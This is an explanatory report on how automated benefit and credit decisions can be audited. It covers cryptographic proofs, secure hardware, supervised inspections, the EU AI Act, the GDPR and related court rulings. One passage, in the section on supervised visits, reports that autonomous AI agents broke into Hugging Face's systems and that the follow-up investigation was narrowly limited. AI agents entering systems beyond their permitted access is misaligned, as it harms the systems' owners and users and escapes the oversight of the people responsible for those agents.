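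The audits varied widely in cost. It cost $0.42 to check whether the recommender ranked a given film lower than it should, at a margin of 5 percentage points, and $10.59 at a margin of 1 point. Comparing demographic groups in the flower dataset cost $108, or about 10 cents an image. The most expensive audit, at $8,456, trained the recommender twice to see how its behaviour changed. A fraud model with 15 inputs is much simpler than an image classifier, so its proofs should be affordable, although ZkAudit was not tried on one. ZkAudit hides the parameters and the data but reveals the model's architecture.

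### The cost for large language models

Cryptographic proofs for language models have become much faster to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for one proof about a model with 7 billion parameters. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but its proofs contain some of the model's parameters, which a company that keeps its model secret may not accept.

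Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports a system that proves every step of the computation of a model with 32 billion parameters. On one graphics processor, a proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, and costs 6.4 cents. A city that wanted a proof of that size for each of 100,000 applications a year would pay about $6,400 annually.

Sable's proofs cover a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, and the organisation would have to use this version for its real decisions too. It picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text, so some decisions could differ. But whole-number arithmetic removes the rounding differences that make language models hard to replay.

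Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's parameters, and the city would reach that number in about ten weeks. For now, the system suits models whose parameters are already public, and auditors who can handle proofs of more than 100 megabytes.

Solberg also describes FlashProve, a new system from Anthropic that does hide the parameters. It can prove outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens a second on one processor. At that speed, a passage of 1,024 tokens takes roughly nine seconds and costs less than a cent if the processor rents for $3 an hour. By default, each proof checks only one token of the output, which could be enough for a one-word recommendation such as "refer" but wouldn't cover the written reasons. FlashProve also doesn't check the random choice of tokens, so it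 can't confirm an answer that the model drew at random.

Proofs of training are further behind. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the parameters takes about two more minutes per billion. But those proving times are for a challenge of 512 tokens, and developers train such models on billions or trillions of tokens.

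To reduce computation, an organisation can prove only a random sample of its model's outputs and link the rest in a hash chain, as *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes. If 1 per cent of the city's 100,000 decisions came from an unapproved model, proofs for 1,000 random decisions would almost certainly expose it, but the woman's own decision would have only a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample. Scaramuzza and colleagues consider full proofs most suitable for audits on demand, where the organisation produces a proof only when someone asks for one. This suits an appeal well, provided the city has kept the woman's input values and the committed model.

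### What a valid proof leaves open

If a clerk added a zero to the woman's income, the city could still give her a valid proof that the committed model returned 0.60. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that software can prove it fetched a figure from a particular source, but not that the source is correct. A commitment to the training data likewise fixes the column headed "fraud" but doesn't establish what the label means. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that ZkAudit doesn't protect against tampering with the data itself.

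The test behind a proof must also be suitable. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that a certificate may be weak evidence about new cases unless the test data are fresh and independent of both the model and its training data. The auditor must also choose the measure of fairness. Scaramuzza and colleagues treat proofs as evidence that an auditor must still assess against the law.

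A proof also depends on assumptions that someone has to check. The firm must have published its commitments before the decisions in question, and the software must implement the mathematics correctly. According to Solberg, Anthropic has computer-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is secure, but it has only tested the programs that carry the protocol out. A proof about a model also doesn't cover what people did with its output, so even perfect cryptography would not reveal that the investigator suspended payment after one minute.

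### Secure hardware and supervised visits

Two other methods let an outsider check a model without taking a copy away. The table compares them with zero-knowledge proofs.

| Method | What outsiders have to trust | Main cost | What it can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | The mathematics and the software | Heavy computation | Calculations on committed data |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the security of the chip | Special processors, with little slowdown | Calculations inside the chip |
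| Supervised visit | The auditors and the terms of their access | Skilled people's time | Models, documents, logs and staff |

Secure hardware relies on a protected area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment, which the computer's other software can't read or alter. When a program starts there, the chip calculates a hash of it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. An auditor who has inspected version 3 of the model can compare its hash with the signed one and confirm that the same version is running. Peng and colleagues rate the slowdown as low but the verification as limited compared with a cryptographic proof.

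During a supervised visit, auditors can use the parameters and files at the organisation's premises without removing them. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors also routinely see confidential records, under contracts and professional rules with penalties for leaks. Auditors on site can also follow up surprising findings, which no proof allows. If investigators appear from the log to spend 40 seconds on each file, an auditor can ask them why.

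The value of an on-site visit depends heavily on its terms. In 2026, autonomous AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers spending six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers could address only seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Although the researchers nominally had deeper access than a black-box auditor, they could not query the main model involved, which is the most basic black-box test.

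For a city's fraud model, a visit by a regulator that sets its own questions is probably the best choice. The model is small, and most of the likely problems are in the labels, the threshold and the investigators' habits, which cryptography can't check. The regulator could publish a hash of the version it inspected and require the city to record that hash with every later decision. If the woman appealed, a replay or a proof could then confirm that the inspected version had produced her score.

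## What records, explanations and audits does the law require?

A regulator can inspect version 3, and the woman can have her score replayed, only if someone has kept the model and the log. The EU AI Act of 2024 will require records for many systems that affect people's rights, but legislators have postponed its main duties. Until then, people in the EU rely mostly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts automated decisions but largely leaves organisations to work out which records they need.

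### When the AI Act's duties start

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are products or parts of products, such as medical devices. The rest have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, managing workers, credit scoring, policing and access to public benefits.

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. Systems covered by product laws have until 2 August 2028. The European Union said the delay was mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules were not ready in time.

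Under Article 111(2), the Act will apply to systems already on the market by the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the city installs version 3 in 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design, the woman may have to wait until 2030 for the Act's protection. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in 2027 may never have to comply, and the supplier can go on selling the same model to others. Article 111(2) covers only systems already on the market, so a new system for a public authority must comply from December 2027, although the law firm Cooley gives 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities in general.

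The city might also deny that its model is high-risk. Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The city could argue that its model only selects files for investigation, but this is weak when a flag stops payment. Some Annex III systems are exempt because they pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But a system that profiles people never qualifies for this exemption, and a personal fraud score is clearly profiling.

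Australia's Robodebt software would probably fall outside the Act. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, whereas Robodebt only applied a fixed formula. A law about AI can therefore fail to cover some very harmful automated decisions.

### Training data and documentation

Article 10 applies to the provider, so the firm must manage its training and test data in a way that suits the system's purpose. It must consider where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what they "are supposed to measure and represent". The last of these is probably the most useful for a fraud model, because it should force the firm to establish whether "fraud" means a proven offence or only an investigation. The firm must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them.

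Testing for bias can require data on ethnicity or health, which the GDPR specially protects. The amendment added Article 4a, which already applies and lets providers and deployers use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They can't give anyone else access to the data, and they must delete it once they have corrected the bias. An outside auditor may therefore be unable to repeat the test. Article 4a doesn't require deployers to test for bias, so a city that has never tested its model can continue without testing it.

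Article 11 requires the firm to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the origin of the training data, the labelling procedures, and signed and dated test reports. Smaller companies can use a simplified form. The documentation is for regulators and official assessors, and the woman has no right under the Act to see it. The city receives separate instructions for use, which must state the system's accuracy and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups.

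Article 18 requires the firm to keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. If a system launched in 2028, the firm could delete its documentation in 2038, even if the system were still in use. The Act sets no retention period for the training data. The firm could delete the old applications and keep only a description of them, and no one could then retrain the model on them with corrected labels.

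### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law provides otherwise. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, part of the European Commission's guide to the Act, deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system and must tell people that they are subject to it.

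The Act lists minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. aai-institute's *Record keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems, which include those used for benefit decisions.

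Article 12 lists three purposes for logs: identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after it goes on the market, and helping deployers monitor its operation. All three concern the system's performance rather than one person's case. A firm might log only daily averages, which could reveal drift, and claim that it had complied. The best reply is that Article 12 also requires traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. A system that can stop someone's income seems unlikely to meet that test without recording the inputs, model version and score for each person, but a regulator or court would have to settle the point.

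Technical standards could settle it sooner. Once the EU has listed a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that providers who follow it meet the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on ISO/IEC 24970, which deals specifically with logging. The standards were still late when the EU postponed the rules in July 2026, so providers had no official benchmark for a good log. If the standards stay late, the Commission can write its own specifications.

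### Is six months long enough?

In the invented case, the city restored the woman's payment after two months, so a log kept for six months would have lasted long enough. If the city had rejected her objection and she had gone to court, the log might well have been deleted before the hearing.

Rights cases often take years. Uber's drivers waited six years for a ruling, and the Feldbrugge judgment came eight years after the applicant lost her sickness allowance. The amendment gives the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, five years to penalise an infringement, but the logs might exist for only six months.

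A 2009 European Court of Justice ruling about Rotterdam suggests that such a short period could be challenged. A resident named Rijkeboer asked the city who had received his personal data over the previous two years. The city could tell him only about the last year, because it automatically deleted older disclosure records while keeping the underlying data for much longer. The court held that this did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would be an excessive burden. The case arose under the law that preceded the GDPR and concerned disclosures rather than scores, so it is only an analogy. But keeping documentation for ten years and logs for six months is a similar mismatch, and storing a benefit log costs very little.

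Six months is a minimum, and "appropriate to the intended purpose" arguably requires keeping logs longer where people have more than six months to appeal. National archive laws may also require public bodies to keep records longer. A sensible policy would be to keep each record until every deadline for challenging the decision has passed, and to stop deletion as soon as someone complains. The Act's articles on logs do not require deletion to stop after a complaint.

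### Who checks the provider and the deployer

Article 43 requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market and again after any substantial modification. For most Annex III systems, including those for benefits, hiring and credit, the provider carries out this assessment itself. It compares the system and its documentation with the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and keeps it for ten years. No outsider takes part, so in ISO's terms this is a first-party audit.

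Providers of biometric systems may need an independent assessor, known as a notified body, but they can assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards. The Commission can extend independent assessment to the other Annex III uses. Independent assessment would be most useful for systems that decide on benefits or jobs, because the people affected can rarely go elsewhere.

Providers also judge for themselves whether an Annex III system qualifies for the exemption from high-risk status. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but according to Cooley, Parliament and the Council refused. They did simplify the entry, deleting the summary of the provider's grounds among other items. The public will see which exemption a provider relies on but not why the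 provider thinks it applies. National authorities can still request the full assessment.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. The assessment must cover the people likely to be affected, the specific harms they might suffer, and the arrangements for human oversight and complaints. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, and must update the assessment when circumstances change. Article 27 doesn't specify how long the deployer must keep the assessment.

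An ordinary private company that uses AI to dismiss couriers has no such duty. This is hard to justify, because losing a job can do as much harm as losing a benefit. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum standard and that national authorities may scrutinise public-sector systems more rigorously before use. By contrast, the paper considers the rules for providers fully harmonised.

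Independent checks will come mainly from regulators. A provider must hand over documentation and logs when a competent authority makes a reasoned request. Under the amended Article 77, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which gets them from the company if necessary. They can still go to the company directly where other laws give them that power.

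The amendment allows the AI Office itself to enter business premises, copy records, question staff, order a company to explain its system or retain data, and appoint independent auditors. However, these powers cover a limited set of systems, mainly those where one company makes both the system and the general-purpose AI model it is built on, and those that are part of very large online platforms. If a language model company sold the city a ready-made welfare agent, the AI Office could inspect the company, but national authorities would still supervise the city.

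Authorities choose whether to use these powers, and the Act doesn't require regulators to audit each system at regular intervals. A company that breaks the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Each member state decides how far its regulators can fine public bodies, so the city might not be fined.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Authorities receive the documents and logs, while Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the deployer must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies even if a person made the final decision based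 on the system's output. Article 86 sets no deadline for the explanation.

Mahale argues that the right to an explanation under Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter. On this reading, people can already demand explanations, but the logs and documentation needed to check them won't be compulsory until December 2027.

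Even the right itself is uncertain for now, because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. A claimant could argue that Annex III identifies the systems clearly enough, and a deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet and that Article 111(2) exempts existing systems anyway. The deployer seems to have the stronger argument, but a court needs to rule on the point.

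Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The research programme AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right. Article 86 is likely to add most where a person played a real part in the decision, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't cover those cases.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

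Article 15 of the GDPR lets the woman ask the city for a copy of her personal data, which should include the inputs and the score. The city normally has a month to reply. If the decision was automated within the meaning of Article 22, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the European Court of Justice interpreted in Dun & Bradstreet.

Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A city would normally need a law to automate benefit decisions, because a benefit is not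 a contract and someone who needs the money is hardly free to refuse consent. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 covers decisions made by simple arithmetic, as in Robodebt.

The SCHUFA judgment of December 2023 made it harder for companies to avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates credit scores and sells them to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the banks made the decisions. The European Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to agree to a contract.

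The court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judgment closes that gap for companies that sell scores.

Its reasoning probably also applies to a city that calculates its own scores, though the facts differ. If the log showed that the investigator upheld every flag within a minute, the city would struggle to deny that its staff draw strongly on the score. Without such records, the woman might be unable to prove that Article 22 applies to her.

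In November 2025 the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. The proposal would also clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would help lenders and platforms more than a welfare office, which relies on legislation rather than contracts. The proposal is in a separate bill from the AI amendment adopted in July 2026, so Article 22 keeps its current wording unless Parliament and the Council pass that bill too.

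### How other rules compare

The table lists the main duties as of December 2026. It covers the rules most relevant to decisions about individuals and leaves out general equality and public records laws.

| Rules | Who must record | Who must explain | Who must audit or assess | Who must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, mostly from December 2027 | Providers keep documentation for 10 years; providers and deployers keep logs for at least 6 months | Deployers | Most Annex III providers assess themselves; public bodies and some companies assess the impact on rights | Providers and public deployers register systems |
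| GDPR | Organisations keep enough to show that they comply | Organisations, on request | Organisations assess risky uses of data; regulators can audit | No specific duty |
| Council of Europe convention | States ensure that someone documents significant systems | States ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision | States ensure that someone assesses risks to rights | Each state decides |
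| UK | Organisations keep enough to show that they comply | Organisations that make significant automated decisions | Organisations assess risky uses of data; the ICO can audit | Central government departments |
| Canada, federal government | Departments document their automated decisions | Departments | Departments assess impact; experts review all but the lowest-impact systems | Departments publish assessments and reviews |
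| US, federal | Lenders keep consumer credit records for 25 months | Lenders that refuse credit | Federal agencies assess their high-impact AI | Federal agencies list their uses of AI |
| California | Employers keep data from automated systems for 4 years | Businesses, on request, from January 2027 | Businesses assess privacy risks | No general duty |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Developers and deployers keep records for 3 years | Deployers, after an adverse decision | No general duty | No general duty |

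The Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights opened for signature in 2024. The EU, the UK, the US and Canada have signed it, but it binds a signatory only after ratification and once the treaty is in force. It requires states to ensure that people can get enough information to contest a decision that an AI system made or substantially informed. This is a better test than a fixed list of documents, because it is based on what the affected person needs. But the treaty doesn't specify the minimum information that records must contain or how long they must be kept. It also lets each state choose how to address risks from private companies that aren't acting for public authorities.

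The UK has loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on almost any lawful ground, unless they rely on specially protected data, such as data on health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Government policy also requires central departments, but not city councils, to publish records of their algorithmic tools.

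British equality law can require public bodies to test for bias. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty because it had never properly checked whether its face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The same duty would apply to a council that uses a model to detect fraud.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to covering the whole decision pipeline. It applies to federal systems that assist or replace officials, including simple rule-based ones. Before launch, a department must complete an impact assessment that places the system on one of four levels, and publish the result. From the second level up, a qualified expert must review the system, and the department must give a meaningful explanation to anyone refused a benefit or service. At the top two levels, a human must make the final decision. Departments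 must also secure the right to test and audit a supplier's software.

The directive is limited because it is an internal government policy. It doesn't bind provinces, cities or companies, and a department that ignores it faces administrative consequences instead of a fine.

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions. The main exception is credit, where lenders must normally give their reasons for a refusal within 30 days. A 2025 White House memorandum requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't generally bind the state and local offices that make many benefit decisions.

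California has some of the most demanding state rules. Since October 2025, employers have had to keep data from automated hiring and management systems for four years, eight times the EU's minimum for logs. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will require many businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. People will be able to ask how the technology affected their case, and they will often be able to opt out. These rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to public bodies, so a Californian in the woman's position could not use them against her city.

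Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required deployers to conduct impact assessments and take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it and then, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. The new law focuses on notice, explanations after adverse decisions, correction of wrong data and human review. These rights help people who know something went wrong in their own case, but without mandatory impact assessments, a pattern across many cases is more likely to go unnoticed.

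In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't repeal them. Local rules can go further than state ones. New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor test certain hiring tools for bias every year.

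## How do secrecy, privacy and contracts obstruct audits?

An organisation that owes someone an explanation or an audit may be unwilling or unable to provide the evidence. A company may want to protect its method, data protection law may require it to delete records, and a public body may have bought a system it has no right to inspect. A dispute in Vienna over a cheap phone contract shows how long a claim of secrecy can delay an explanation.

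### The €10 phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her too great a risk. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

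Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK only a score and a statement that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score indicated that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment that had lost her the contract. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the company. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK no further information after that, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough.

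CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court asked an expert what the company would have to disclose. The expert listed:

- the personal data used in the calculation, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company gave her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data get the same value, such as age bands
- a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers

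CK could recalculate her score with the first four items. But many formulas would produce the same score for one person, so a company could invent one that fits. An invented formula would be very unlikely to fit the scores of hundreds of other people, which is presumably why the expert wanted the list of scores. Checking the formula against that list would also require data about those people, who have their own right to privacy.

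The Vienna court referred the case to the European Court of Justice (CJEU), which held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand them. It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does. If the Vienna court confirms that the two results conflict, the company must explain why.

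An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must hand the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would compromise a business secret. The judges held that a state can't decide this in advance, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

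### Can the affected person verify anything?

The Vienna court asked whether an explanation must be detailed enough for the person to check that it is true, warning that companies could otherwise give false information. The CJEU did not expressly grant a right to that much detail. CK can check her personal data, because the GDPR separately entitles her to a copy, and she can demand the credit profile that the phone company actually used, but a counterfactual gives her much less to check.

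Suppose the city tells the woman in the invented case that it would have paid her if she had supplied one more document. In the simple two-input model, her recent move added 0.20 to her score. If the real model instead added 0.20 because she was born abroad, the city's statement would still be true. She could supply the document and see whether the city paid her, but she would learn nothing about what added the 0.20.

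Most of the checking therefore falls to the authority or the court. This is reasonable if they have the expertise, but Vienna's enforcement office had accepted an explanation that contradicted the company's own assessment. The European ruling also came more than five years after CK first won in court, and few people would persist that long over a contract worth €120 a year. To check properly, a court should ask for everything on the expert's list, even if it lets the person see only part of it.

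### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Spain's Supreme Court went further for a watchdog than the European court did for CK. BOSCO is government software that decides who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, and BOSCO returns a green or red flag that the company must follow. BOSCO gives no reasons when it finds that someone doesn't qualify.

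Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. It argued in court that BOSCO wrongly rejected widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the law did not demand. The national transparency council granted Civio the technical specification and test results but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision. According to Civio (2025), one government official argued that someone with the code could use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

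The Supreme Court ruled for Civio in September 2025. In the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the judges accepted that copyright covered the code. But copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment. Those aims matter less when the state has written the software to carry out a public duty. The government could also limit the risk of misuse by making Civio promise to keep the code confidential or use it only for agreed purposes.

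On security, the government argued that attackers could find flaws in the code and reach sensitive data, such as whether an applicant was a victim of gender violence. The judges replied that releasing any source code carries some such risk, and that if this alone justified a refusal, nobody could ever obtain the code of a public system. They added that outside scrutiny can expose flaws early enough to fix them, and that Spain had published the code of its COVID-19 contact-tracing app.

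The judges also held that a description of how BOSCO works was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether the instructions matched the law. The European ruling that a formula is not an explanation seems to contradict this because it dealt with a different need. CK had to understand one refusal well enough to contest it, while Civio wanted to audit a system in which a single error could affect thousands of applicants.

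Civio believes that the ruling applies to every algorithm that public bodies use in ways that affect citizens. That may be too optimistic, because the judges weighed the facts of this case, including that the state had created the software itself and that no independent authority supervised such programs. Judges would probably give more weight to a private supplier's copyright. BOSCO checks fixed legal criteria, so its code should contain the whole method, but an auditor would learn much less from the code of the city's fraud model without the parameters, the threshold and the definition of "fraud" in the training data.

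### The Houston teachers' case

From 2011 to 2015, the Houston school district rated teachers partly by a score that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, but in three successive years only 20.3, 24.4 and 25.0 per cent of them left. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which neither verified the scores nor paid anyone else to do so.

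The teachers' union sued. According to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with far more access to the code than any teacher would get. Each score depended on the results of other teachers' students, so nobody could verify a score without data on all those students. The district told teachers that it could not correct a single score without paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores.

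The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed by the time they wanted an independent test, and an appeals court held that they had been entitled to one. The Houston judge reasoned that teachers were likewise entitled to test the accuracy of their scores. The US Constitution did not require SAS to reveal its trade secrets, but the district could not violate its employees' rights because of them. The proper remedy was "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

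This solution is attractive because the public body that chose a secret system bears the consequences of the secrecy. The ruling is a fairly weak precedent, though, because the judge decided only that the claim could go to trial. The judge also rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were an irrational way to measure teaching. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* reports that the district then settled. The American Federation of Teachers, the union's national body, said that the settlement in effect ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

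The constitutional right to due process protects people against the government, so teachers at a private school could not have used the same argument. A court may also tolerate more secrecy if the score is only one of several factors. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. Houston's district made a similar argument, but the judge found it implausible because the district had targets for removing teachers. Records of how often officials depart from a score would help a court decide whether the score determines the outcome or is only one factor.

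### The case for secrecy

The best reason to keep a fraud model secret is probably that people could game it. If the city announced that a recent move adds 0.20 to the score, a cheat could give an old address. The argument is weaker for facts that people can't easily fake, such as age. It fails where people would lower their scores by doing what the city wants, such as sending in missing documents.

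A company also has a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying a method that took years to develop. But competitors could copy little from false positive rates, the log of one person's decision or the date a threshold changed. A supplier might lose sales if people learned that its system often wrongly flags honest applicants, but it would lose them because the system is defective, not because someone stole its method.

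Third parties' privacy is a stronger objection to full disclosure. The expert's list in the Vienna case could expose strangers' credit scores, and a welfare model's training data contain other claimants' family and financial histories.

These are good reasons to limit who sees the evidence and what they may do with it, but not to prevent everyone from checking it. The EU AI Act takes this approach to source code. A regulator can demand the code of a high-risk system only if it needs the code to assess compliance and tests and documents have proved insufficient. It must then keep the code confidential.

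### Sensitive data and deletion

A test for ethnic bias normally requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR bans organisations from using unless an exception applies. The GDPR also requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need and delete it afterwards. These rules exist because data that can reveal discrimination can also be used to discriminate, as in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax authority used nationality as an input to its risk model.

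The original AI Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use specially protected data to look for bias. A city that wanted to test a model it had bought needed another legal basis. Article 4a, part of the July 2026 amendment, extended the permission to deployers, so a city can no longer easily claim that the law stops it from testing. Because the city can't share the data and must later delete them, it could let an auditor write the test and watch staff run it. Amsterdam had a similar arrangement with journalists, but they had to trust the totals they received.

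Article 4a also doesn't supply data that nobody collected. The city could ask for volunteers, though they might differ from other applicants. It could also use aggregate figures from a statistics office, as researchers did for the Dutch student finance agency.

Deleting records on request can distort an audit. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 honest applicants, a false positive rate of 10 per cent. Those 100 people have the most reason to want their records deleted. If 40 of them get their records deleted and nobody else does, the remaining records will contain 60 false positives among 960 honest applicants, a rate of 6.25 per cent. The city can prevent this by adding each case to an anonymous count before deleting the record, although people in very small groups may still be identifiable from the counts.

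Privacy rules allow much of the record-keeping that audits need. An organisation can refuse to erase data that the law requires it to keep or that it needs for legal claims. Minimisation means keeping only what a stated purpose requires, and checking decisions for errors and discrimination is a legitimate purpose. The city can store names separately from the decision records and keep ethnicity data away from caseworkers. It would find it harder to justify keeping every claimant's full file forever in case an auditor asked for it.

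### Police, migration and national security

Some of the most serious decisions are the hardest to audit. The AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe convention lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and the 2025 White House memorandum on federal AI excludes national security systems.

The AI Act covers many police and migration systems, but authorities register them in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. If a police, immigration or asylum authority develops its own high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on the authority's premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance can read it.

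When police process data to investigate crime, a separate EU directive applies instead of the GDPR. It allows states to restrict people's access to their data where disclosure could harm an investigation. People can then ask the data protection authority to check the data on their behalf, but the authority may tell them only that it has made the necessary checks. In 2023 the European Court of Justice held that people must be able to challenge that reply in court.

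Secrecy is easy to justify during a live investigation, because a suspect who learns what the police know can destroy evidence. A system's overall error rates rarely help any particular suspect, so keeping them secret is much harder to justify. Governments also tend to define security too broadly. Spain's government cited public security to keep the code behind an electricity discount secret, and two courts accepted this before the Supreme Court rejected it. An inspector with security clearance can examine a secret police system without making it public, so national security is a weak reason to exclude independent inspection altogether.

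### Contracts that leave nothing to audit

Houston's school district rejected requests for the scoring method partly because it didn't have a copy. The Texas Attorney General maintains that a public body can't escape its disclosure duties by signing a contract, and that a trade secrecy claim needs specific factual evidence. Those are good rules, but a right to see public records doesn't help much if the public body never obtained the records.

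The city in the invented case could end up in the same position if the firm runs the model on its own servers. The city has the most leverage before it signs the contract. The table lists terms that would prevent the most likely problems.

| Contract term | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| The firm supplies a full log of every score in a format the city can read | The firm charges for the log or deletes it |
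| The firm announces each new version and keeps the old ones | Nobody can replay the woman's score |
| An auditor of the city's choice may inspect the system in confidence and publish the findings | The firm refuses access or blocks an unfavourable report |
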